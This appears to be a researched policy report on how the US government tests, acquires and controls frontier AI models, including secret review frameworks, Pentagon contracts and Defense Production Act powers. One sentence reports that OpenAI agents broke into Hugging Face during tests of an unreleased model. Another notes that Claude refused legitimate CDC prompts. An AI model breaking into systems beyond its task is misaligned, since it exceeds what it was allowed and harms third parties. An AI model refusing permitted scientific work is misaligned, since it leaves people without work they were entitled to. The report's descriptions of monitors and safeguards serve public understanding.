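Beyond testing, Section 2 of the order directs CISA to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An agency that tests a model before release may therefore later use it.

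### The clause on licensing

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This answers the fear that Sacks raised in May, but it only prevents officials from using Section 3 as the legal basis for a licensing system. They could still use another law, and the order's general provisions leave each agency's existing legal authority intact. Those provisions also state that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a company that thought a voluntary review had turned into a license could not sue based on the order alone.

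Within two weeks, the administration used a different power to place export controls on Mythos 5 and on Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this effectively took both models off the market until Anthropic had strengthened their security. The controls did not rely on Section 3, so they did not breach the clause.

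Some supporters of the voluntary approach were also wary. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said the order tries to avoid the "deeply concerning implications" of mandatory licensing, but he warned against letting the order become a way to punish companies for political reasons. Warner said he would watch for attempts to use the testing partnerships to make companies change their products or terms of service.

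Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing after Trump had rejected the May draft, thought having no order was the greater danger. Without one, the government would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that officials set case by case. An order would at least provide stable rules. This was a good argument for the order as written, but it depended on companies and the public being able to learn the rules.

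### The August framework

Officials had until August 1 to work out the details with developers. On August 3 a White House official said they had finished on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

The next day White House staff went through the document with a group of companies that reportedly included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Forlini adds that "a variety of smaller companies" attended, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room. The attendees could not photograph or scan the document, and *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (Axios, 2026) reports that they have since had to rely largely on memory.

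The public knows about the terms from people who attended the meeting or heard about it. The most detailed account is Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

| Term | May draft | Signed order | August framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Those above a classified hacking threshold | Same | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
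| Government access | Up to 90 days before trusted partners | Up to 30 days before trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release |
| Who decides or reviews | NSA director decides, after consulting others | Same | Officials from several offices review |
| Open models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Choice of trusted partners | Developer and government together | Same | Unknown |

The reported definition of a covered model is hard to reconcile with the order, which calls for a measurable threshold of hacking ability. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", and the second term could also cover biological weapons or other dangers that the order's benchmark does not measure. Officials may be able to use the classified threshold to determine which models are covered, but companies seem to have less guidance. One source told Axios that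 the government was in effect telling developers that they would know a new frontier model when they were making one.

During the review, models would sit in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. On that reading, the limit would be a serious drawback for developers, because AI companies use unreleased models in their own work. A company that took part could lose a month of that use while competitors that stayed out kept theirs. The limit would also reduce a real danger, as OpenAI's agents had recently broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during tests that involved an unreleased model. But the reported wording could also refer to government employees, in which case the limit would protect the developer. It is unclear from the reports whose computers would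 hold the model.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which would let testers study a nearly final product. But a company that learns of a flaw just before launch has less time to fix it and more reason to release the model anyway.

Sources also told Axios that the framework has no process for public reporting when an unreleased model causes harm. Five weeks after the meeting, companies still did not know how to start a review or which officials would have access to their models.

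### Why the text is secret, and who objects

The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, so policymakers had expected to see the framework. The White House has not fully explained why it is withholding the document, and it did not respond when Semafor asked. The official who announced the framework's completion said that when things are unclassified "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Some details, such as where the government stores models, might help an attacker. That would justify removing those details, but it is a weak reason to withhold the definition of a covered model or how a company applies.

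Smaller developers that were not at the meeting complain that they do not know what they would be agreeing to, and Semafor reports concern in the industry that such companies will stay out of the framework for that reason. Many companies with less advanced models may fall outside it anyway. Nolan found that some still worry that customers may come to prefer models that look "government-approved", which only the leading companies would have.

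Companies that release their weights openly have more reason for the same worry, because the framework excludes open models. It also states that nothing in it restricts those models after release. The exclusion spares their developers a review, and some observers think it will help them catch up. But Nolan reports that open-weight companies do not know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

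The exclusion also leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says the framework was never the right tool for them because it is "a pre-release cooperation mechanism". He seems right, since Moonshot AI would have no reason to show an unreleased model to the NSA, and the agency can test the model without permission once its weights are public. Excluding American open models is harder to defend on those grounds, because their developers could cooperate before release, and nobody can withdraw the weights afterward.

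Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, called the result a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than Biden's policies. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, complained that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only the companies can read it. Publishing the text would partly address both complaints.

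### Whether anyone has used it

The companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan, but that does not show that any of them signed a document or submitted a model. Semafor reported that officials told companies they would hold a public event about the framework later in August. On September 9, a White House official told Axios that work with industry to put the framework into practice was continuing. On September 10, CBS News found that the White House had still not released the text.

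The best-documented government reviews of that summer came before the framework. Officials reviewed the two Anthropic models in June and worked closely with OpenAI before it launched GPT-5.6 on July 9. Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026), the White House also told OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. The government could therefore get early access to the most capable models, and influence their release, without the framework. The framework could make this process more predictable, but not by much for a company that has no copy.

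### Allies in the queue

In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US agencies review new models before UK AISI does, Stan reported. The request raised a question that companies already had in May, when a source told Axios they were unsure whether giving a model to the US government for up to 90 days would stop them from sharing it with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests.

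The order does not settle this, because it does not define "other trusted partners". If UK AISI is one of them, the request follows the order's sequence, in which the US government goes first. If it is not, the White House was asking for more than the order provides, since nothing in it puts the British institute second. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify. The British government did not respond to Axios' questions.

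Developers want to release models quickly, so it matters which institute tests first. The two institutes have tested models in parallel before, but if UK AISI has to wait for an American review of up to 30 days, the developer must either delay the release or give the British testers less time. A shorter British test could deprive developers and the American public of warnings like those UK AISI has given in the past.

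### The September accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on September 29, after a roundtable with Trump. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan focused on independent audits and "robust internal controls". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also lists oversight by company boards and calls the accord voluntary. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the commitment as a path toward self-regulation and in many ways a positive step.

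As these accounts describe it, the accord concerns how companies supervise themselves and does not appear to add any duty to share models with the government. Independent auditors may need access to a company's models, but that would not give the NSA access. The signatories also differ from the companies that have announced testing agreements with CAISI. Microsoft has such an agreement but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed it but are not among the five developers whose agreements NIST has announced.

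## How does a frontier model get onto a classified network, and who controls it there?

The best public evidence of how a model gets onto a classified network comes from the lawsuit Anthropic filed after the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists undisputed facts about Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's model for national security users.

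Many of these facts come from Anthropic's evidence. The Pentagon had accused the company of being able to disable or alter Claude during a military operation, so Anthropic had a motive to show that it could not interfere with a deployed model. But the Pentagon, which was well placed to contradict Anthropic about military systems, offered no evidence against its account. It eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

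### Claude Gov, from delivery to replacement

US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025. Anthropic's role in deployment was to provide the model to either the Pentagon or a prime contractor, a company that deals with the government directly and brings in other suppliers. One route was through Palantir, whose Maven software helps military staff analyze intelligence and identify targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), Claude was used on classified networks as part of Maven, so people there used it through Palantir's product.

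Before anyone could use a new Claude model for operations, cloud providers and the Pentagon tested its security and evaluated its behavior. Evaluators gave it prompts that resembled real work, then compared its answers with people's answers and with baseline results from models. Anthropic only responded to the Pentagon's feedback and requests, and did not run or supervise this work. In CAISI's tests, by contrast, the developer can keep the model on its own servers and decide which version the testers see.

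Once the Pentagon has approved a Claude model and it is deployed, the model cannot change or degrade on its own, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. The company has to train a complete replacement, which goes through the same tests, so some repairs are slow. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day because it ran the product itself. A flaw in the weights of Claude Gov would remain until a replacement had passed its tests, although the contractor could add its own filters or limit who used the model.

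### What Anthropic gave up

After delivery, Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The district court compared Claude Gov with the commercial version of Claude, which has three kinds of protection.

Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions more reliably, and because training shapes the weights, its effects are present in every copy. The company also runs safeguards on the commercial model that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes block it. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives prompts a risk score but cannot block a request or change an answer. Anthropic cannot see the scores. The Pentagon and its contractors presumably can, since the model runs on their systems, but nothing public shows who reads the scores or how they respond to high ones.

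The third protection is a usage policy. By January 2026 the version for the Pentagon's suppliers allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. But the court called this "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

Anthropic would therefore have learned that a military user had broken the ban only if someone told the company. For example, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know the answer when Bloomberg News asked him whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war.

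The government also had reasons to want a model with fewer refusals. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A filter designed for the public can block a government scientist's legitimate work on dangerous diseases, and it could also block an intelligence analyst's questions about weapons.

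Anthropic's main remaining control was that it could decline to supply its next model, but the Pentagon could keep running the copy it had. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, which directs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude in the bombing of Iran even after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had banned Anthropic's products. Hegseth had allowed a six-month transition, and Anthropic had offered to help with it. Anthropic could not have cut off the military remotely even if it had wanted to do so immediately.

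Replacing Claude took months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said on September 10 that about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven had moved months earlier, and Michael expected the rest to follow by the end of September. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic (Federal Times, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Michael said the Pentagon's earlier reliance on a single model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because any developer can fall behind its rivals.

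### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

OpenAI's arrangement with the nuclear laboratories is less well documented than Claude Gov, but it is public that the weights are on Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer. OpenAI said in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to put o1 or a similar model there. It eventually delivered o3, in the briefcases that Vox described. Carrying the weights by hand avoids sending them over a network, where an attacker might intercept them, but people have to guard them in transit.

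Triad National Security, the private contractor that runs Los Alamos National Laboratory for the NNSA, holds this copy. Researchers from all three nuclear laboratories can use the model, but that does not normally let them copy its weights. Los Alamos has not said who has the deeper access needed to copy them.

The announcements also omit how OpenAI would replace o3, what limits it placed on the laboratories' use, and what happens to the weights when the partnership ends. Venado has no outside connection, so a newer model would probably need another physical delivery. The laboratory's August 2025 statement named o3 as OpenAI's latest reasoning model, but OpenAI has since released several generations of better models.

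### The "any lawful use" memorandum

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth sent the Pentagon's leaders and commanders a new AI strategy. In it, the Department of War (2026) committed to using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

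The Pentagon had not published the standard wording when lawyers discussed the memorandum on LexBlog, but the basic effect is clear enough. An "any lawful use" clause would have let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans if its lawyers found a legal way to do it, which Anthropic's policy prohibited. The clause would have removed the Pentagon's only promise to Anthropic about how it would use Claude.

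Hegseth argued to Anthropic in February that a supplier should not hold a veto over the military. Elected officials, unlike a software company, answer to voters for how the country fights. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) objects that the law is too permissive to be the only limit. In a July letter to Hegseth, she pointed out that no law bans lethal autonomous weapons and that the Pentagon regularly buys large commercial datasets containing Americans' personal information. Both points can be true, but a company that agrees with Warren can act on this only by negotiating an exception or declining the contract.

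Even with the clause in a contract, a model trained to refuse certain requests will still refuse them, and a filter around it will still block them. A customer that wants to use a model for any lawful purpose in practice also needs some control over these safeguards, and that control became an issue in the contracts with OpenAI and Google.

Hegseth also told the Chief Digital and AI Office, which manages the Pentagon's AI contracts, to arrange for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion". For a model like Claude Gov, the cloud providers' and Pentagon's tests would have to fit into that month. A new "Barrier Removal Board" could waive requirements that are not in statute. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that a model might do something its developers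 did not intend. The same memorandum requires military systems to have parts that the Pentagon can swap quickly. A developer that refuses to supply its next model has less bargaining power if a rival's can take its place.

Civilian agencies may get similar rights. The General Services Administration has proposed a clause that would require contractors to grant an irrevocable license to use an AI system for "any lawful government purpose", according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026).

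### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on February 27, the same day Trump and Hegseth announced their measures against Anthropic. The agreement expanded a 2025 contract, worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes for the military. Anthropic, Google and xAI had similar contracts.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a clause that lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes". But the company listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It said it would enforce them by controlling the deployment. The models run only in a cloud, so the Pentagon cannot load them onto a drone or other "edge" device. OpenAI operates the safety software around the models and can update its classifiers, the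 programs that look for forbidden uses. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers stay involved. OpenAI said it would not provide models that lack safety training or have their "guardrails off".

If this works as described, OpenAI has a technical way to check on its customer that Anthropic lacked. A contractual ban is more useful to a developer that can detect violations. But OpenAI did not name the cloud provider or explain who controls the computers. It also did not say whether the classifiers can block a request or only flag it, or whether the cleared staff can tell anyone outside the network what they see.

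The limits in the contract are narrower than the red lines. The contract bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control", and the Pentagon could change its own policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published text does give a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, January 25, 2023, but elsewhere it refers to "applicable" law and directives, which a court could read as including later versions.

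OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. This is convincing for a drone that has to keep working after it loses its data link, but less convincing for a model in a data center that selects targets and sends them to a weapon somewhere else. In that case, OpenAI would have to rely on its classifiers and the contract.

On March 2 OpenAI and the Pentagon added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. OpenAI said the Pentagon had also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he did not believe this exclusion was in the contract, because it would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence work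 on Iran. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI was more worried about the word "intentional", calling it a "get out of jail free card". An analyst who collects Americans' messages while watching a foreign target could say the surveillance was unintended.

Government records support some of OpenAI's account. The Intercept sued for the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act and in September published what it had received. The amended contract of February 27 provides for OpenAI engineers to work with the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in each region. The government blacked out the entire section titled "System Oversight", which is the part most likely to show what OpenAI can monitor.

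The same lawsuit produced a document in which the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the document was labeled version P00003 of the contract, and that both parties had signed a separate paper on February 6 agreeing to a version with that number. OpenAI says the document was an early draft and that the Pentagon removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. It is unclear whether the final contract included the wording, but OpenAI's own account confirms that the Pentagon asked for it.

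### Google, xAI and the May 2026 agreements

Google amended its existing contract on April 27 to make its Gemini models available on classified networks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) quotes the permitted use as "any lawful government purpose". Google confirmed that it supports classified projects, but the contract details come from The Information's reporting, which other outlets have repeated.

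On that reporting, Google gave up more than OpenAI. According to the wording PYMNTS quotes, the parties agreed that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. "Should not" is weaker than "shall not", and the sentence doesn't make clear whether human oversight would make mass surveillance acceptable too. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* adds that Google has no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google must also help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its own. More than 600 Google employees signed a letter to the company's chief executive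 about the work.

Much less is known about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* reports that Hegseth, while visiting Musk's rocket company SpaceX, announced plans to put xAI's Grok models on classified and unclassified networks. Warren dates the classified agreement to February 2026 and notes that SpaceX now includes xAI. None of the Google or xAI documents released to The Intercept has an oversight section like OpenAI's. This is weak evidence that their oversight terms differ from OpenAI's, because the government had not yet handed over either company's classified contract.

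The Pentagon announced agreements with a larger group on May 1. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. All eight are to deploy their technology for "lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Level 6, which hold secret data, and Impact Level 7, a less formal label for the most highly classified networks.

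At the time of the announcement, some companies were already on contract while others were still settling the details, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense. The Pentagon did not disclose start dates or payments. The eight companies also have different roles. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies, which can supply the computers that other developers' models run on. Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia, had not yet released a model to the public when Warren wrote in July. Michael also said the group included open-source suppliers. Control of an open model's weights is hardly in question, because they are already public.

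By September at least two of the companies' models were in use. Michael told reporters that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok faster than both. He was defending the Pentagon's decision to drop Claude, so his comments are better evidence that the models were in use than of how well they worked.

The Pentagon also offers models on GenAI.mil, a separate, unclassified platform for its whole workforce. ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini there on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). A company's presence on GenAI.mil does not show that its models have reached a classified network.

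Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether their terms were identical. She wrote that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing beyond the phrase "lawful operational use", despite earlier requests. The table lists the publicly known terms, including those known only from press reports.

| Deployment | Usage limits | Location of weights | Developer staff on site | Model updates |
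|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Gov | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare; enforceable only by contract | With the Pentagon or a contractor; exact sites undisclosed | Undisclosed | A newly trained model replaces the old one after fresh tests |
| OpenAI: Los Alamos | Undisclosed | Venado supercomputer | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI: Pentagon | All lawful purposes, with limits on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions | A cloud; operator undisclosed | Cleared engineers, including at combatant commands | OpenAI can update its classifiers; terms for new models undisclosed |
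| Google: Pentagon | Any lawful government purpose; reported wording against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but no veto | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Google reportedly changes safety settings on request; terms for new models undisclosed |
| xAI (SpaceX): Pentagon | Lawful operational use; any other limits undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection: Pentagon | Lawful operational use; any other limits undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

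## What could the government do to a company that refuses?

No law requires a company to share a model, so officials who wanted to overcome a refusal would have to use statutes Congress wrote for other purposes, such as rationing metal in wartime or keeping sabotaged equipment out of military networks. Of these, only the Defense Production Act (DPA) could make a company hand something over. The others let the government restrict a company's sales or stop buying from it.

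### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the DPA in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct industry for national defense. The main power to compel companies is in Title I, at 50 U.S.C. 4511(a). Part of this power is routine, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. The president can require a company to fill a government order before its other orders. Under such an order, an AI company would have to serve the Pentagon first, but with the same model that everyone else gets. Agencies regularly use this power for defense purchases, including software.

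Title I also lets the president make a company accept a contract and lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. The government used these broader powers to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, found that presidents had otherwise barely used the allocation power since the 1950s.

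The president only has to consider an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", which is a low bar. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the Trump administration put $42 million toward a gas pipeline to New York after the president found that natural gas capacity was critical to defense. The money came under Title III, which covers financial support for industry, but the finding shows how broadly a president can read the phrase.

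A second condition may apply. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must also find that the material is scarce and that the government could not otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Scarcity would be hard to show for an AI model, since anyone with the weights can copy them, although the computers that run it are scarce. But the statute applies this condition to controlling the "general distribution" of a material in the civilian market, and the government would argue that an order to one company for one model doesn't control general distribution.

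Willfully disobeying an order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine would be trivial for a large AI company, but its executives would take the threat of prosecution seriously.

The Act no longer lets the government seize a model's weights. Congress allowed the Act's power to requisition property to expire in 1953, as the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. The government would have to order a copy under a contract and pay for it.

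That makes Title I better suited to getting a model onto a classified network than to testing one before release. Anthropic had already supplied Claude Gov to the Pentagon, so officials could describe another copy as an ordinary order. CAISI does not normally buy the models it tests, and a company does not sell a model it has not released. A Commerce Department regulation, 15 C.F.R. 700.13(c), lets companies reject priority orders for items they do not supply, unless the department directs otherwise.

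No frontier developer is publicly known to have received a compulsory Title I order for its model. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Act in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), but designated the company a supply chain risk instead.

### Can an order demand a different product?

Lawyers disagree most about whether the government can use Title I to get a model that the company does not offer. In Anthropic's case, that model could have been the existing Claude without the limits in Anthropic's contract, or a version retrained to remove its safeguards. Courthouse News reported that the Pentagon's threat might have covered either one.

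The government's argument is strongest if it asks for no changes to the model and rejects only the contract terms. The weights would be identical, so it could say it was ordering an existing product. Meeting the demand would require no technical change, because Anthropic could not monitor or block the Pentagon's use of Claude Gov. The statute lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary, and a court could read that as covering conditions of use. Baker notes that agencies including the Federal Emergency Management Agency already take the broader view that companies can be forced to accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily make.

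Anthropic's best reply is that its usage limits are part of the service it sells. No customer could buy Claude without them, so the government would be demanding a new product. Baker argues that Congress had to state clearly that the president could order new products, and it did not. The Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine supports him, because it makes courts skeptical when officials find vast powers in vague laws. The Commerce regulation also lets a company refuse a buyer that will not accept its regular terms of sale, but the department can override this protection.

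Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the DPA applies to AI, thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably favors the government. That seems right for the contract terms, although an expert quoted by Courthouse News said the government had never used the DPA to dictate a company's terms of service. A judge would have little precedent to rely on.

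The government's case for forced retraining is weaker. It could point to the DPA's definition of "services", which includes developing a critical technology item. But a retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the company's engineers would have to build it. Rozenshtein compares this with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests, finding that the government wanted authority "that Congress chose not to confer". The Pentagon would start from a stronger position with the DPA, because the FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, a general law that helps courts carry out their other powers.

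If a company's choices about how its model should answer are editorial decisions, the First Amendment might also stop the government from requiring retraining that would make the company express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some decisions about what an algorithm shows people are protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends.

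Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, called the threat against Anthropic probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history. Their criticism assumes that the Pentagon wanted a redesigned model. Rozenshtein thought the Pentagon more likely wanted only to drop the contract limits, which would be a smaller demand and easier to defend.

Versions with reduced safeguards fall in between. Developers already make them and lend them to CAISI for tests, so a company could not easily claim that it would have to invent one, though it could still say that it had never sold one. A company that cooperates with testing may therefore give the government a slightly better argument for ordering the same version later.

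### Information demands under Title VII

Under section 705 of Title VII of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. 4555), the president can require reports from a company, inspect its records and premises, and take sworn testimony. Officials can use these powers to administer the Act or to study whether American industry can support national defense. They must generally keep the information confidential if the company asks, unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defense.

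President Biden applied this power to AI in Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023. It told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, certain very large models. Until the department set its own threshold, the rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, or 10^23 if they learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to report:

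- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from attack
- who owned and held the weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, including tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons or hacking.

Companies that acquired very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. He revoked only the order, so he or a later president could bring back the reports without asking Congress.

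None of this required a company to provide its model. Officials could learn that a test had found a dangerous ability, but they would have to rely on the company's account of it. The words "inspect" and "property" in Section 705 might support a demand to examine a model on the company's own computers. That would be a new use of a power that agencies mostly exercise through surveys.

The legal weakness of the reporting rule in Biden's order is its link to industrial capacity. Critics argued that Congress meant the government to study what factories could produce, not to run continuing safety checks on one kind of product. Rozenshtein notes that Republicans called the rule overreach, even though it required far less than Hegseth threatened to require.

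### Whether the Act is in force

Most of the DPA expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress acts. A stopgap spending bill moved the date from September 30 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The House cleared the bill 370 to 48 on September 1, and the president signed it the next day, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

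Congress had not passed another extension by November 30. Senator Mike Rounds said lawmakers expected another stopgap, lasting until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The stopgap would probably extend the DPA too, but it would need a provision to do so.

The Act has lapsed before, most recently in October and November 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that during a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts or add priority to existing ones. They can arguably still place priority orders under contracts that already had priority. But the text of Section 705 lets the president keep demanding information for two years after the Act ends.

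A longer renewal might narrow Title I. The DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688) would extend the Act to September 2031, but let the president use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. As of August, the Senate had no matching bill, according to the Congressional Research Service. Presidents often declare national emergencies, so the new condition would not stop a president determined to use Title I. But the president would have to name the emergency publicly, and the company could argue in court that its refusal was unrelated to that emergency.

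### The two supply chain statutes

The government can also exclude a supplier that it considers a security risk. The Pentagon can do this under 10 U.S.C. 3252, which covers national security systems such as those used for intelligence or for commanding forces. The statute defines the risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert such a system to spy on it or disrupt it. If the Pentagon finds a significant risk, it can reject the supplier's bids or tell a contractor not to use the supplier for that system.

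Before the Pentagon can exclude a company, its heads of acquisition and information technology must jointly recommend doing so, based on an intelligence official's risk assessment. The secretary must then find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also notify Congress. In some cases the Pentagon can keep its reasons secret, and the statute then bars a court from reviewing the exclusion in a bid protest, the usual way to challenge a purchasing decision.

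Congress gave every executive agency a similar power in 2018, in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (41 U.S.C. 4713). This power covers information technology more generally and defines the risk more broadly, as sabotage by "any person". An agency could therefore accuse the supplier itself without calling it an adversary. The supplier gets more opportunity to defend itself, because the agency must normally give notice and allow 30 days for a reply. The agency can postpone both if there is an urgent national security need.

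| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Pentagon and the military departments | The head of any executive agency |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies buy |
| Who might do the sabotage | An adversary | Any person |
| Supplier's right to respond first | None in the statute | Notice and 30 days, unless urgent |
| Court review | Limited if the Pentagon keeps its reasons secret | Petition to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days |

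*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used the 2018 law against Anthropic on March 4, 2026, with immediate effect. Anthropic challenged the determination in two courts five days later. The company had earlier assumed that Hegseth was relying on Section 3252, and said the government had never before publicly applied a supply chain risk designation to an American company.

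Neither statute can make a company deliver a model, but they can cost it federal sales and drive away other customers who also work for the government. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* found no clear precedent in procurement law for such a broad ban. Congress passed an explicit law when it wanted to stop contractors from using Huawei's equipment even in their other work.

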